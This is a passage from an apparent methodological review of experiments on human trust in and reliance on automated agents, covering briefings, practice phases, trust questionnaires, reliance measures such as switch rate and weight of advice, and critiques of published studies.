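The groups used the automation to a similar extent even though their estimates differed. This seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' results, but their participants made only forty predictions and saw one summary of the model's performance, whereas Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people days of experience. Mayer and colleagues also found that their descriptions affected how much people depended on automation at first, but the effect faded with use. A short experiment may therefore exaggerate how much a briefing matters to someone who will use an agent for months. A false low figure is a more serious problem for research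 on perceived capability, because it can distort people's estimates for days.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) studied a model's confidence in its predictions together with its stated and observed accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time may be nearly certain about one case and close to guessing on the next, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference.

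### Describing what the agent does badly

A briefing can also explain when the agent is likely to fail. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 adults in the UK, most of whom had little familiarity with AI for detecting skin cancer. Each saw 15 photographs of skin lesions with a model's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. After each photograph, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy.

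Everyone learned the model's overall accuracy beforehand, but the rest of the briefing varied by group. One group saw no examples of the model's output. A second saw examples in which the model was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's output for the same lesion.

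Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference to people's ratings. The clearest difference was between the group that learned about the distortions and the group that saw no examples, which Ventura and colleagues take as partial support for disclosing limitations. But the first group also saw examples, which could explain the difference. A better comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the distortions, and there the researchers found no significant difference. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the disclosure had any effect.

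Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing. The model did better on some of the five sets of cases than on others. The set people saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust ratings, and the briefing explained a further 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally. The set mattered much more than the briefing for calibration, which the researchers measured as the distance between a rating and a benchmark such as the model's accuracy on that set. On average, the set explained 31% of the variation in this distance for trust ratings, and the briefing explained about 3%.

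Some of this larger gap is arithmetic. If everyone rated the model at 70% whatever they saw, people given a set on which it was 70% accurate would appear perfectly calibrated, and people given a 50% set would be off by 20 points, although neither group had noticed anything about the model's performance. Participants also never learned the correct diagnoses. They could look for warning signs in the photographs and scores, but they could not directly check how often the model was right. That may be why their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

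A description of an agent's limits is probably most useful when people can act on it. Someone who knows that Blue misses knives lying edge-on can check for those herself and leave the rest to Blue. If she is told only that Blue is wrong on 10% of images, she doesn't know what to check. However, a detailed description starts to work as training, so an experimenter studying how people learn from experience may prefer to leave it out.

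### Expert, novice or AI

Labels can change people's opinion of an agent without giving information about its accuracy. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues ran an online experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task, in which participants believed the advice they received came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then included mistakes, then was perfect again.

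People trusted the supposed expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and they estimated the three's reliability in the same order. Trust fell when the mistakes began and recovered after they stopped. People forgave all three to a similar extent, so there was no sign that they judged an AI's mistakes more harshly than a person's.

This ranking is consistent with the soldier-detection experiment, in which people expected a program to do much better than a human. The human in that experiment was an earlier participant, who was presumably no expert at finding camouflaged soldiers. In both experiments people ranked the machine above an amateur, and only Rieger and colleagues also compared it with an expert. A result about trust in "humans" and "AI" therefore means little unless readers know how expert the humans were.

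An experimenter can also describe the software itself as an expert or a novice. Mayer and colleagues report that Madhavan and Wiegmann did this in 2007, in a task much like our luggage example. When the aid was right 90% of the time, the label had no effect on how much people used it. When it was right only 70% of the time, people at first followed the "expert" more than the "novice", but used the "expert" less as they saw it make mistakes. A label could therefore show no effect in a pilot test with a very accurate agent but still affect how much people use a less accurate one.

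People may not take advice, whether it is labeled as coming from a human or a machine. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, participants screened X-rays with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and they made too little use of both. The effect of the word "AI" may also change over time, since someone who uses a chatbot every day will probably interpret the word differently from someone who has only read about such systems.

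### Checking that people understood and believed the briefing

Participants may not believe a briefing even when it is simple and true. Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023), in *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, put 48 people in two simulated self-driving vehicles, a car and a small vehicle for sidewalks. Before the first drive in each, the experimenter told them that the hardware and software were 100% reliable. Yet of the 33 people who described their initial feelings in interviews afterwards, 17 had distrusted their first vehicle, 12 had trusted it and 4 had been neutral. One participant recalled being "not completely sold" on the idea that the car could handle every complex situation.

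These participants could have believed the figure and still distrusted the vehicle. A vehicle with no faults can still take a blind corner faster than its passenger would like, as one participant complained the sidewalk vehicle did. Some participants may also have taken the instruction to monitor the automated driving as a warning. The briefing did not make clear whether "100% reliable" meant that the vehicle never breaks down, never crashes or never does anything alarming.

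Hunter and colleagues could see the effect of the briefing because they measured trust right after it, before anyone had driven. Among participants who preferred a cautious driving style, all five aspects of trust then rose significantly by the end of a short tutorial drive. If the researchers had first measured trust after the tutorial, they might have credited the briefing with trust gained from the drive.

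An experimenter can ask "What did the instructions say about Blue's accuracy?" to check whether a participant read and remembered the figure, and "How often do you expect Blue to be right?" to check whether she believes it. Ventura and colleagues checked understanding by requiring correct answers to two questions about the task and the bonus payment. They also tested whether participants had taken in the information about limitations. The group that had received it scored 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.4 for the others.

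Researchers can reasonably repeat the briefing for a participant who cannot remember the capability figure, and exclude her if that fails. It would be a mistake to exclude someone who remembers the figure but doesn't believe it, because her disbelief is part of what the experiment measures. Excluding people like her would also leave a sample of unusually trusting participants.

### Is it fair to withhold the figure?

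Whether to tell participants an agent's accuracy depends on the purpose of the test. A test of how well a product's documentation works has to show participants that documentation. In a test of how well people learn an agent's capability from experience, stating the capability gives them the answer. Withholding it can also be realistic, although people who buy real products can often read specifications and reviews. Mayer and colleagues point out that people often have to use unfamiliar automation with only their expectations to guide them. Even when a developer publishes an accuracy figure, it may not apply to the user's own cases.

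A more serious objection is that withholding the figure deceives people. Withholding it is easier to defend than giving a false one, because the experimenter can be open about it. A consent form can state that participants will not learn how accurate the agent is until the end, so they can decide whether to take part on those terms and be cautious about the agent if they do. Someone who has read a false figure has no reason to be cautious. Withholding the figure does little harm when the agent is software that finds knives in simulated luggage, but it would be hard to justify if the agent were advising participants about their own health or savings.

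Yin and colleagues' experiments are a borderline case. The researchers argue that their accuracy statements were "not a deception", because they had built four real models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on the 500 speed daters. The models made identical predictions for the forty dates in the experiment, so each statement was true of the model it described. However, the researchers had picked those dates so that every model would score 80%. A model with 95% accuracy would score that low on twenty randomly chosen dates less than 2% of the time, so participants who took the 95% as a guide to the dates they saw were misled.

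This is still better than inventing a figure, and it gave the researchers the groups they needed, which differed only in the accuracy statement. Barg-Walkow and Rogers could argue that they needed false statements because they wanted to know what happens when an introduction is wrong. Rieger and colleagues could make a similar argument about labels, since real experts and novices would have given different advice. In such cases, the experimenter has to correct the false impression afterwards.

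The 60% figure still affected people's estimates after four days of experience, so a vague remark in the debriefing that "some of the information was inaccurate" probably won't correct them. The experimenter should give the agent's actual accuracy and explain why the earlier figure was false. She can then ask for one more estimate to see whether the correction worked. Correcting the estimates matters most when the agent is a real product that participants might come across again.

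People may also feel differently about having taken part once they know what the experimenter hid. Ventura and colleagues debriefed their participants and had each create a code word, so that anyone who objected to what they learned could later ask for their data to be deleted without giving their name.

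## What does a familiarisation phase teach, and how long should it last?

A briefing can explain how a task works, but most people need practice before they can do it smoothly. In the luggage experiment, a participant might use practice images to learn what a knife looks like on an X-ray. She also learns the controls, such as which key accepts an agent's advice. If Blue and Green take part in the practice, she also starts to learn how capable they are.

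If an experiment is meant to measure how people discover that Blue is better than Green, the practice trials must not reveal how capable the agents are. Otherwise, participants will have learned some of this before the measured trials begin. An experiment on how people treat a familiar agent instead needs enough practice for participants to get to know it.

### Practice that leaves the agent out

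The simplest way to hide an agent's capability is to have people practise alone, as Dekarske, Kong and Joshi's participants did before they met the autonomous searchers. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people likewise practised moving through a virtual maze before they were offered a robot guide. However, people who practise alone cannot practise accepting an agent's advice or giving it commands. They also learn how hard the task is, which may change what they expect of a machine.

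Participants can learn the controls by practising with a stand-in agent that isn't used in the measured trials. In *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2019), participants did ten practice trials with an automated monitor that was always right, then worked with seven less accurate ones. They knew that each set of trials used a different monitor, so they learned nothing definite about the next one from the practice. But after working with a perfect monitor, they may have thought less of one that was 80% accurate. Practising with a stand-in whose advice is never revealed to be right or wrong would teach the same controls without setting that standard.

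The practice material should differ from the test material. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), participants used a video-search tool to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules. The tutorial demonstrated the tool on a rule that was not in the test.

### A document, a training round or neither

When participants are supposed to know the agent before the measured trials, the experimenter has to choose how to introduce it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this with 60 university students and staff, nearly all of whom had plenty of video game experience.

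Each participant flew one aircraft in a simulated surveillance mission while a software agent flew another. They had four minutes to identify targets on a map and fly closer to the hostile ones to identify their weapons. Flying close risked damage, which the agent's aircraft withstood better than the participant's. The participant could leave the agent on automatic, set its priorities or steer its aircraft directly.

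Twenty people read a six-page document about how the agent planned its path and made decisions, and what it did well and badly, then practised flying without the agent. Another twenty had a training round with the agent but no document. The remaining twenty practised without the agent and were told only what it was for and how to command it. Everyone then played four rounds with the agent.

| Preparation | Average score per round | Standard deviation of scores | Quiz score out of 3 |
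|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Training round with the agent | 1295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Neither | 1275 | 236 | 1.50 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants took the quiz, which asked what the agent would do in three situations, only after the fourth round. By then the unprepared group had played with the agent for 16 minutes and may have partly caught up. Bowers and colleagues also gave everyone a trust questionnaire at that point, but they don't report comparing the groups' answers. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a document or a training round makes people trust an agent more.

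The groups did play differently, especially in the first two rounds. Both prepared groups sent the agent to identify weapons more often, which made good use of its tougher aircraft. The unprepared group started doing this only in later rounds. People who had trained with the agent were also more willing to leave it on automatic. Six people in the other two groups said they avoided that mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment in rounds that counted. Those who had read the document steered the agent by hand the most, and eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read.

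The document also led to more cautious play. Many of its readers left all the dangerous work to the agent and kept their own aircraft undamaged. This typically earned about 1,300 points, 600 for the targets and 700 for full health. To score much more, a team had to finish early, which required the participant to take some of the risk because the agent couldn't identify every weapon in time by itself.

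Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document made people too cautious to reach high scores. But many of the people who took the risk lost more points from damage than they gained by finishing early. People who read the document scored about the same on average as everyone else, and in the final round they had the highest average of the three groups. Their caution looks like a fault only if a record score matters more than avoiding a crash, which it probably doesn't on a real surveillance flight.

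The researchers recommend combining a document with structured training and free exploration, but they did not test the combination. The recommendation seems sensible because each method taught people something different.

### First impressions

When the agent does take part in practice, its early mistakes can affect how people judge it later. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with 40 photographs of insects and spiders labelled by a simulated classifier, which got 19 right. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others all the wrong ones. They had to judge whether each label was right, and rated their trust after every five photographs. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

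Among the people with training, those who saw the correct labels first gave a higher final estimate of the classifier's accuracy, although everyone saw the same 40 labels. Their trust started high and fell as the errors appeared. Trust among those who saw the errors first started low and hardly recovered, and only 8 of these 27 people said that their trust had risen. One noticed that the classifier had become much better but still distrusted it because its earlier mistakes "were too scandalous".

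This seems to conflict with Luebbers and colleagues' study of robot-arm videos, in which people judged the robot most harshly when its failures came last. The number of failures may explain the difference. The robot arm failed only twice, while the classifier got 21 labels wrong in a row, which might make anyone give up on it. A normal practice phase contains far fewer mistakes, so they probably affect later trust less than they did in the entomology study.

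For people without training, the order made no detectable difference. They overestimated the classifier's accuracy either way, probably because they couldn't tell which labels were wrong. Practice with an agent teaches people little about its capability if they can't recognise its failures. When Robinette and colleagues piloted their maze study, some people followed a lost robot for more than 15 minutes before they realised anything was wrong, so the researchers chose failures that were easier to spot.

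The kitchen study by Nourani and colleagues suggests that good and bad first impressions both cause problems. Some of the 110 students in the analysis began with rules that the search tool handled well, and others with rules that it handled badly. Those who saw its strengths first got more answers wrong, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first later underestimated its accuracy on the things it recognised well. The order explained only about 6% of the variation in each measure, but an experimenter can easily avoid the problem by mixing easy and hard cases throughout the practice.

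People may also follow an agent after seeing it do badly. In an experiment described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead volunteers to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building rather than to the marked door the volunteers had come in through.

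All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it guide badly. The researchers tested other kinds of failure in smaller follow-up studies. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit.

In the virtual maze, by contrast, self-reported trust dropped by 53% when the robot performed badly, and people's decisions about using it again mostly matched their reported trust. The researchers suggest that the real robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. The smoke is a simpler explanation for some of the behaviour, because it filled the way back to the entrance and gave people a good reason to go the other way, whatever they thought of the robot. A group that faced the same smoke without a robot would have shown how many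 people chose the back exit anyway.

### How many trials before ratings settle?

Practice meant to produce a settled opinion of an agent has to last until the opinion stops changing. An earlier experiment, *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2017), had 21 people inspect drinking glasses in a simulated factory. They had to pass or examine each glass before seeing it, so their only evidence was a monitor's warning light. After seeing the glass, they rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Everyone did 30 trials with each of four monitors, beginning with one that was always right. The other three were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and came in random order.

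Average trust levelled off after 13 trials for the perfect monitor, 20 to 25 for the 90% and 80% accurate monitors, and 26 for the 70% accurate one. The 2019 experiment used the same task with 30 people and seven monitors, with accuracies from 30% to 90%. By the fifth trial, average trust already followed the order of the monitors' accuracy. Yu and colleagues found no significant change between trials 25 and 30 in trust or in people's estimates of accuracy. People apparently need only a few trials to tell good monitors from bad ones, but many more to settle on how good each one is.

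In both experiments, trust tended to grow when people worked with the more accurate monitors and to shrink with the less accurate ones. The 2017 paper puts the dividing line between 70% and 80% accuracy, and the 2019 paper puts it at 70%.

Neither the 25 trials nor the 70% is likely to hold for other agents. The participants received clear feedback after every trial on a very simple task, and Yu and colleagues ask how many trials more complex systems would need. Both experiments also stopped at 30 trials per monitor, so they couldn't show whether trust would have changed again later. Finding no significant change over five trials with 30 people is also weak evidence that trust had stopped changing.

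The threshold is the accuracy at which trust ends up roughly where it began, so anything that changes people's initial trust, such as a more flattering briefing, could move it. The perfect monitor that everyone used first may have raised the threshold. The threshold also has little to do with whether a monitor is useful. Guessing about the glasses by coin toss would be right half the time, so even the 70% monitor helped a lot. But for Ross's participants, who did better alone, a 75% aid was worse than none.

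An average can also hide differences between people. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Do I Trust a Machine?*, divided the 21 participants of the 2017 experiment into two groups by their final trust. With ratings converted to each person's own range, as in Dekarske, Kong and Joshi's study, the average final trust of 13 people ranged from 0.08 to 0.73 across the three imperfect monitors. For the other eight it ranged from 0.70 to 0.94. The groups would be expected to differ in trust, since the researchers used it to form them, but they also behaved differently. The first relied less on the 70% monitor by the end, while the second followed all four monitors about equally often and showed no threshold. Chung and Yang (2024) found three types of trust change among 130 people who worked with an automated threat detector.

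### What ten practice trials can show

In the 2017 experiment, the exact number of mistakes each monitor made depended on chance. This matters more in a practice phase because practice is usually short. Suppose our participant practises on ten images with Blue (90% accurate) and ten with Green (60%). If chance determines whether each recommendation is right, how often will Green do at least as well as Blue?

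The binomial distribution gives the answer. If an agent has a probability *p* of being right on each trial, the probability that it gets exactly *k* out of ten right is

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten trials are the right ones. For Blue to get exactly nine right, there are ten ways to place the one mistake, so the probability is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 38.7%. The same formula gives Green a 4.0% chance of nine right and a 0.6% chance of ten, which makes 4.6% for nine or more. Multiplying 38.7% by 4.6% gives a 1.8% chance that Blue gets nine right and Green at least equals it. Doing this for each of Blue's possible scores and adding up the results covers every case:

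| Blue's score | Chance of that score | Chance that Green does at least as well | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 0.6% | 0.21% |
| 9 | 38.7% | 4.6% | 1.80% |
| 8 | 19.4% | 16.7% | 3.24% |
| 7 | 5.7% | 38.2% | 2.19% |
| 6 or less | 1.3% | 63% or more | 0.84% |
| Total | | | 8.3% |

About eight in 100 participants would therefore finish practice having seen no advantage for Blue, and two or three of those eight would have seen Green do better. With 20 practice images per agent, the share who see no advantage for Blue falls to 1.6%. But if two agents are right 80% and 70% of the time, the weaker one has about a 40% chance of doing at least as well as the stronger over ten trials each.

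A fixed quota of mistakes removes the problem, because Blue then always gets nine right and Green six. Yu and colleagues used quotas in 2019, with the 80% monitor making exactly two mistakes in every ten trials. But if the positions are random, one participant may see Blue's only mistake on the first image and another on the last. Since first impressions can matter, the experimenter should balance these positions across participants. Participants can also spot a quota for every ten trials more easily than one over 30, and those who do will know that Blue's tenth answer will be wrong if the first nine were right.

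Even with a quota, ten trials give little evidence of an agent's accuracy. An agent that is 70% accurate would get at least nine out of ten right about 15% of the time, so a participant who has seen Blue get nine right can reasonably doubt that it is 90% accurate.

### Choosing the length

It makes sense to let people practise the task itself until they reach a fixed standard, because some learn faster than others. The standard has to be hard to reach by luck. Suppose participants practise alone on up to 60 luggage images, in sets of ten, and pass as soon as they get eight right in one set. Someone who guesses between "knife" and "no knife" has a 5.5% chance of passing on each set, and a 29% chance of passing within six sets. If the sets contain 20 images and the pass mark is 15, a guesser passes only about 6% of the time over the same 60 images, while someone who is normally right on 75%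 of images passes about 94% of the time.

This method suits only practice without the agents. If Blue and Green took part, slow learners would see more of their advice and begin the measured trials knowing more about the agents. Practice with the agents should therefore last the same number of trials for everyone.

At the end of practice, the experimenter can ask each participant how many of the next 100 images she expects Blue and Green each to get right. If she practised alone, her answers should be close to those she gave after the briefing; if they have changed, the practice has affected her view of the agents, perhaps by showing her that the task is harder than it looked. If she practised with the agents, her new answers replace the earlier ones as the baseline for the measured trials.

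An experimenter who wants to measure settled opinions needs to know whether ratings have levelled off. The best way to find out is to run a pilot well past the point where they seem to level off. She should decide beforehand the largest change she would treat as negligible, such as three points out of 100 over ten trials, and check that the whole margin of error around the measured change falls within that limit. She should also look at each participant's ratings, because one person's rising trust can cancel out another's falling trust in the average.

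Boredom limits how long such a pilot can be. Some people in the 2017 experiment found 30 trials too many, and Yu and colleagues suggest asking for a rating only every third trial. If people get bored before their ratings settle, the experimenter can spread the practice over two days, or accept that the study will measure opinions that are still changing.

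## How are trust and reliance recorded over repeated trials?

Once the measured trials begin, the experimenter can ask participants what they think of an agent, record what they do with it, or both. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) counted thirty measures that researchers had used. The most common was a questionnaire the researchers had written themselves, often with just one question. Such questionnaires are quick to write, but they make it hard to compare experiments.

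### Questionnaires

The most widely used published questionnaire is the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury introduced in 2000. Participants rate twelve statements, usually from 1 to 7. Seven are about trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are about distrust, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is deceptive".

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all twelve. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, using ratings from 1,485 people who had watched staged videos of trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single scale fitted the answers poorly, while separate scales for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. With a combined score, someone who finds a chatbot useful but worries about its motives can look as if she has no opinion. If she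 answers 6 to every statement, she scores 4.3, close to the 4 that someone with no opinion would get by answering 4 throughout.

The statements also come from research on older kinds of automation. One task in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) was planning a trip with a language model, and it is hard to know how people would interpret "The system provides security" in that setting. The study kept most of the questionnaire's wording but added lists of related words, such as "Lie" and "Betray" after the statement about deception. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of such questionnaires. Changes like these may alter what a questionnaire measures, and researchers rarely check whether they do.

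The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine statements, four about understanding ("I understand the system's limitations") and five about performance ("The system performs consistently"). Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, developed it for military users. Kohn and colleagues classify it as a measure of how trustworthy a system seems, which is not quite the same as trust. The total can also be hard to interpret because the understanding and performance scores can move in opposite directions. When a participant learns that Green often misses knives, her understanding score should rise and her performance score should fall.

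### Single ratings and estimates

Researchers who want a rating after every trial usually ask a single question. In Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), *Adjust for Trust*, people solved 30 problems with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task, considering everything they had seen so far. Other researchers ask how confident people are in the AI's answer to one problem. Those ratings will vary with the difficulty of the problems, even if people's opinion of the AI stays the same.

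An even quicker method is to have participants press a button to show whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. This hardly interrupts the task, but it doesn't show how large each change was, so someone who presses "up" three times and "down" once may still end with less trust than she started with.

Some experimenters ask for trust ratings only after each block of trials. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an aid's reliability changed from block to block. Participants' scores rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust ratings did not. The scores are weak evidence that participants noticed the changes, because anyone who follows an aid to the same extent throughout will score higher when it is more reliable.

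The experimenter can also ask participants to estimate Blue's capability. The best time to ask is before the next image appears, so that the answer doesn't depend on how hard that image looks. Unlike a trust rating, the estimate can be compared directly with Blue's actual capability, but "50%" may mean either that the participant thinks Blue is guessing or that she has no idea how capable Blue is. Kohn and colleagues also warn against using such estimates alone to measure trust. The maze study, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, included six statements about trust and one question about roughly how accurate the AI was.

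### What asking costs

If each statement takes five seconds to rate, Jian's questionnaire takes a minute, so using it after each of 40 trials would add 40 minutes to a session. TOAST would add 30 minutes, and a single rating would add a little over three. Experimenters therefore usually give the long questionnaires only at the start and end of a session, or during breaks between blocks.

A participant who gets tired of rating her trust may repeat her last answer, which makes her trust look settled when it may not be. Asking only every third or fifth trial reduces this risk, but then the experimenter can't tell which trial caused a change.

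Asking people every few minutes whether a system is deceptive may also make them suspicious, because they may start to wonder why the experimenter wants to know. Even after a neutral question about trust, people may act in a way that fits the rating they just gave.

To test whether asking about trust changed behaviour, Srinivasan and Thomason left out the trust question for some participants. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people who rated their trust switched to its answer 48.6% of the time, compared with 49.9% for people who didn't. Final accuracy was also similar, at 61.9% and 60.2%. This is reassuring, but the groups in this part of the study generally had about 30 people, so the comparison could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Srinivasan and Thomason also did not ask whether people had become suspicious. An experimenter worried about suspicion can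 keep the statements about deception and harm for the final questionnaire.

### Answer, see the advice, answer again

Behaviour is often easier to record than opinions, because participants have to act on every trial anyway. They usually answer, see the advice and answer again, as in Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition task. If our participant first answers "no knife" and changes her answer after seeing Blue's advice of "knife", the experimenter counts a switch. The *switch rate* is the share of disagreements in which she switches.

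A simpler measure is how often her final answer agrees with Blue's, but she can agree with Blue without relying on it. Suppose she ignores both agents. She is right on 75% of images and Blue on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 67.5% of images and both be wrong on 2.5%, so she will agree with Blue 70% of the time. By the same calculation, she will agree with Green, which is right on 60% of images, only 55% of the time. An experimenter who looked only at agreement would wrongly conclude that she relied more on Blue than on Green.

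The switch rate avoids this problem but leaves fewer trials to analyse. In 40 trials with Blue, she would disagree with it on about 12. Blue would be right on about nine of those and wrong on about three. Her over-reliance score, the share of Blue's mistakes that she switches to, would therefore depend on about three images. Srinivasan and Thomason also had few usable trials per person when they tried to calculate individual scores, and they pooled the trials of many people for their main results.

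Recording switches also misses some kinds of reliance. Our participant may become more confident and stop looking at the image when Blue agrees with her first answer, but the experimenter records no switch. She may also switch because her first answer was a guess.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, an experimenter can measure how far a participant moves towards the advice. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

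weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose our participant estimates the weight of a suitcase from its X-ray. Her first estimate is 16 kg, Blue estimates 24 kg, and she settles on 18 kg. She has moved 2 kg of the 8 kg between her first estimate and Blue's, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored Blue, and 1 means she adopted its answer. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes people as averaging their own judgement with the machine's, which would give a weight of 0.5.

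The formula works badly when the advice is close to the first answer. If she starts at 23 kg, Blue says 24, and she ends at 25, the weight is 2, although she has barely changed her mind. If her first answer and Blue's advice are both 24, the formula divides by zero. Researchers can leave out such trials or limit the weights to between 0 and 1, but either choice affects the average.

An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the participants copied it and half ignored it. People also sometimes change an estimate just because they get a second chance to think. A comparison group that answers twice without seeing any advice shows how much of the movement comes from that.

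### Handing over the task

In some experiments, participants choose whether to do a task themselves or let the agent do it. Kohn and colleagues regard handing over a task that one could do oneself as a strong sign of trust. This choice is easy to observe, but boredom and self-confidence also affect it.

Experimenters can also record how often people check an agent's work before accepting it. Checking normally takes time, and some researchers add a delay, such as 30 seconds, so that people don't check everything. People with little else to do may check even the work of an agent they trust.

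When a study includes several agents, participants can divide their reliance among them. *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (2021) introduced the *multi-arm trust game* for this purpose. In each of 120 rounds, the player gets 40 points to keep or divide among three partners. Any points a partner accepts are multiplied by four, and the partner returns some of them. Half the players believed their partners were people and half believed they were computers, but all three partners followed a script.

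For the first 70 rounds, every partner returned three points for each point it had accepted. The partners differed only in how often they were available: one in every round, one in about every third round and one in about every sixth. If a partner was unavailable, the player got her points back unchanged. Players gradually sent more to the partner that was always available and less to the others. The researchers interpret this as an undeserved loss of trust in the less available partners.

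But the players had a good reason to do this even if they trusted all three equally. A point sent to the partner that was always available came back as three. A point sent to the partner that was there every third round came back as three a third of the time and as one otherwise, an average of about 1.7. The average for the least available partner was about 1.3. Players would therefore earn the most by sending everything to the first partner. The points alone could not show whether availability also affected trust. It may have, because a questionnaire at the end showed higher trust in the first partner (3.6, compared with 2.9 and 2.8).

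After round 70, all three partners returned only what the player had sent. Players quickly sent less to the partner that was always available and briefly sent slightly more to the other two. Most of this change happened within three rounds, before many players could have learned that the least available partner had changed too. The researchers interpret it as an attempt to build trust with new partners, but the players may just have been looking for a better deal. The result is also based on only 33 people, because the researchers removed 11 of the original 44, mostly because their choices looked erratic.

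### A helper that sorts bullets

In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) report an experiment they ran for the Institute for Defense Analyses to test whether scores on the TOAST questionnaire predict what people do. Participants imagined working in a factory where they had to send full bullet cartridges to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse. A program called Helper could do the sorting for them, and the experiment recorded two ways of handing work over to it.

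Helper was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% for the rest. Half of each group read an explanation of how Helper worked, and the other half read a placebo text of similar length that explained nothing about it. Everyone then practised the controls with a different Helper, which sorted cupcakes and doughnuts. They also sorted some bullets and casings without help.

In the first part, participants made single decisions. They saw a closed box and read where Helper planned to send it. They could do nothing and let Helper go ahead, or press the space bar, wait a second, see the object and sort it themselves. Each correct decision earned a point. Participants could complete up to 60 trials, but with a five-minute limit they averaged 49.

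In the second part, participants decided before each block of four objects whether they or Helper would sort all four. Each mistake in a block carried a penalty of between 1 and 100 points, which participants knew in advance. There were up to 15 blocks, in random order. Participants completed TOAST before practising, after the single decisions and after the blocks.

Porter and Fealing analysed 294 people. Their average TOAST scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

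| Helper's accuracy | Before practice | After single decisions | After blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.52 | 5.57 | 5.27 |
| 60% | 5.59 | 5.20 | 4.96 |

Trust in the 60% Helper fell during the single decisions, while trust in the 90% Helper stayed about the same. During the blocks, both groups lost trust by a similar amount. Porter and Fealing suggest that people may have disliked being unable to change their minds within a block. The penalties may also have made mistakes more annoying. Even the 90% Helper would make at least one mistake in about a third of blocks of four.

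We should read the questionnaire cautiously because people gave high ratings to statements such as "I understand the system's capabilities" before they had used Helper, and half of them had read nothing about how it worked.

On average, people's use of Helper settled at trial 15.4 of the single decisions, but 125 people (43%) made the same choice from the first trial onwards and 36 (12%) never settled. If Porter and Fealing counted the people who never settled as settling at the very end, the remaining 133 must have settled at around trial 20 on average. The people who never varied their choice may have had a firm opinion or, as Porter and Fealing suggest, may just have been bored. People with the 60% Helper seemed to take slightly longer to settle, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had predicted the opposite.

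Final TOAST scores had essentially no correlation with reliance (r = −0.03). With 294 people, the study would probably have detected even a modest correlation of 0.2. Taken at face value, the result suggests that asking people about trust does not help predict how much they will rely on an agent.

Porter and Fealing correlated trust with the slope of a curve showing how each person's choices changed as the penalty rose, not with how often that person used Helper. Suppose one participant trusts Helper completely and gives it every block, while another distrusts it and gives it none. Neither participant's choices change as the penalty rises, so both have a slope of zero. Trust could therefore have predicted the use of Helper very well and still have had no correlation with the slope.

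Each person's slope was also unreliable because it came from about 12 yes-or-no choices. The curve fitted the averages well, explaining 78% of their variation, but those averages combined nearly 300 people. The share of people who sorted by hand also ranged only from 56% to 69%, depending on the penalty.

The bonus gave people another reason to avoid Helper. To earn 50 cents in the second part, someone with the 90% Helper had to finish with no more than ten penalty points, but she could expect about 110 if she let Helper sort all 15 blocks. A participant who could tell a cartridge from a casing was therefore better off sorting by hand, even if she trusted Helper to be right nine times out of ten. Only 36 people earned this bonus, and once someone had lost it, further penalties did not affect her pay.

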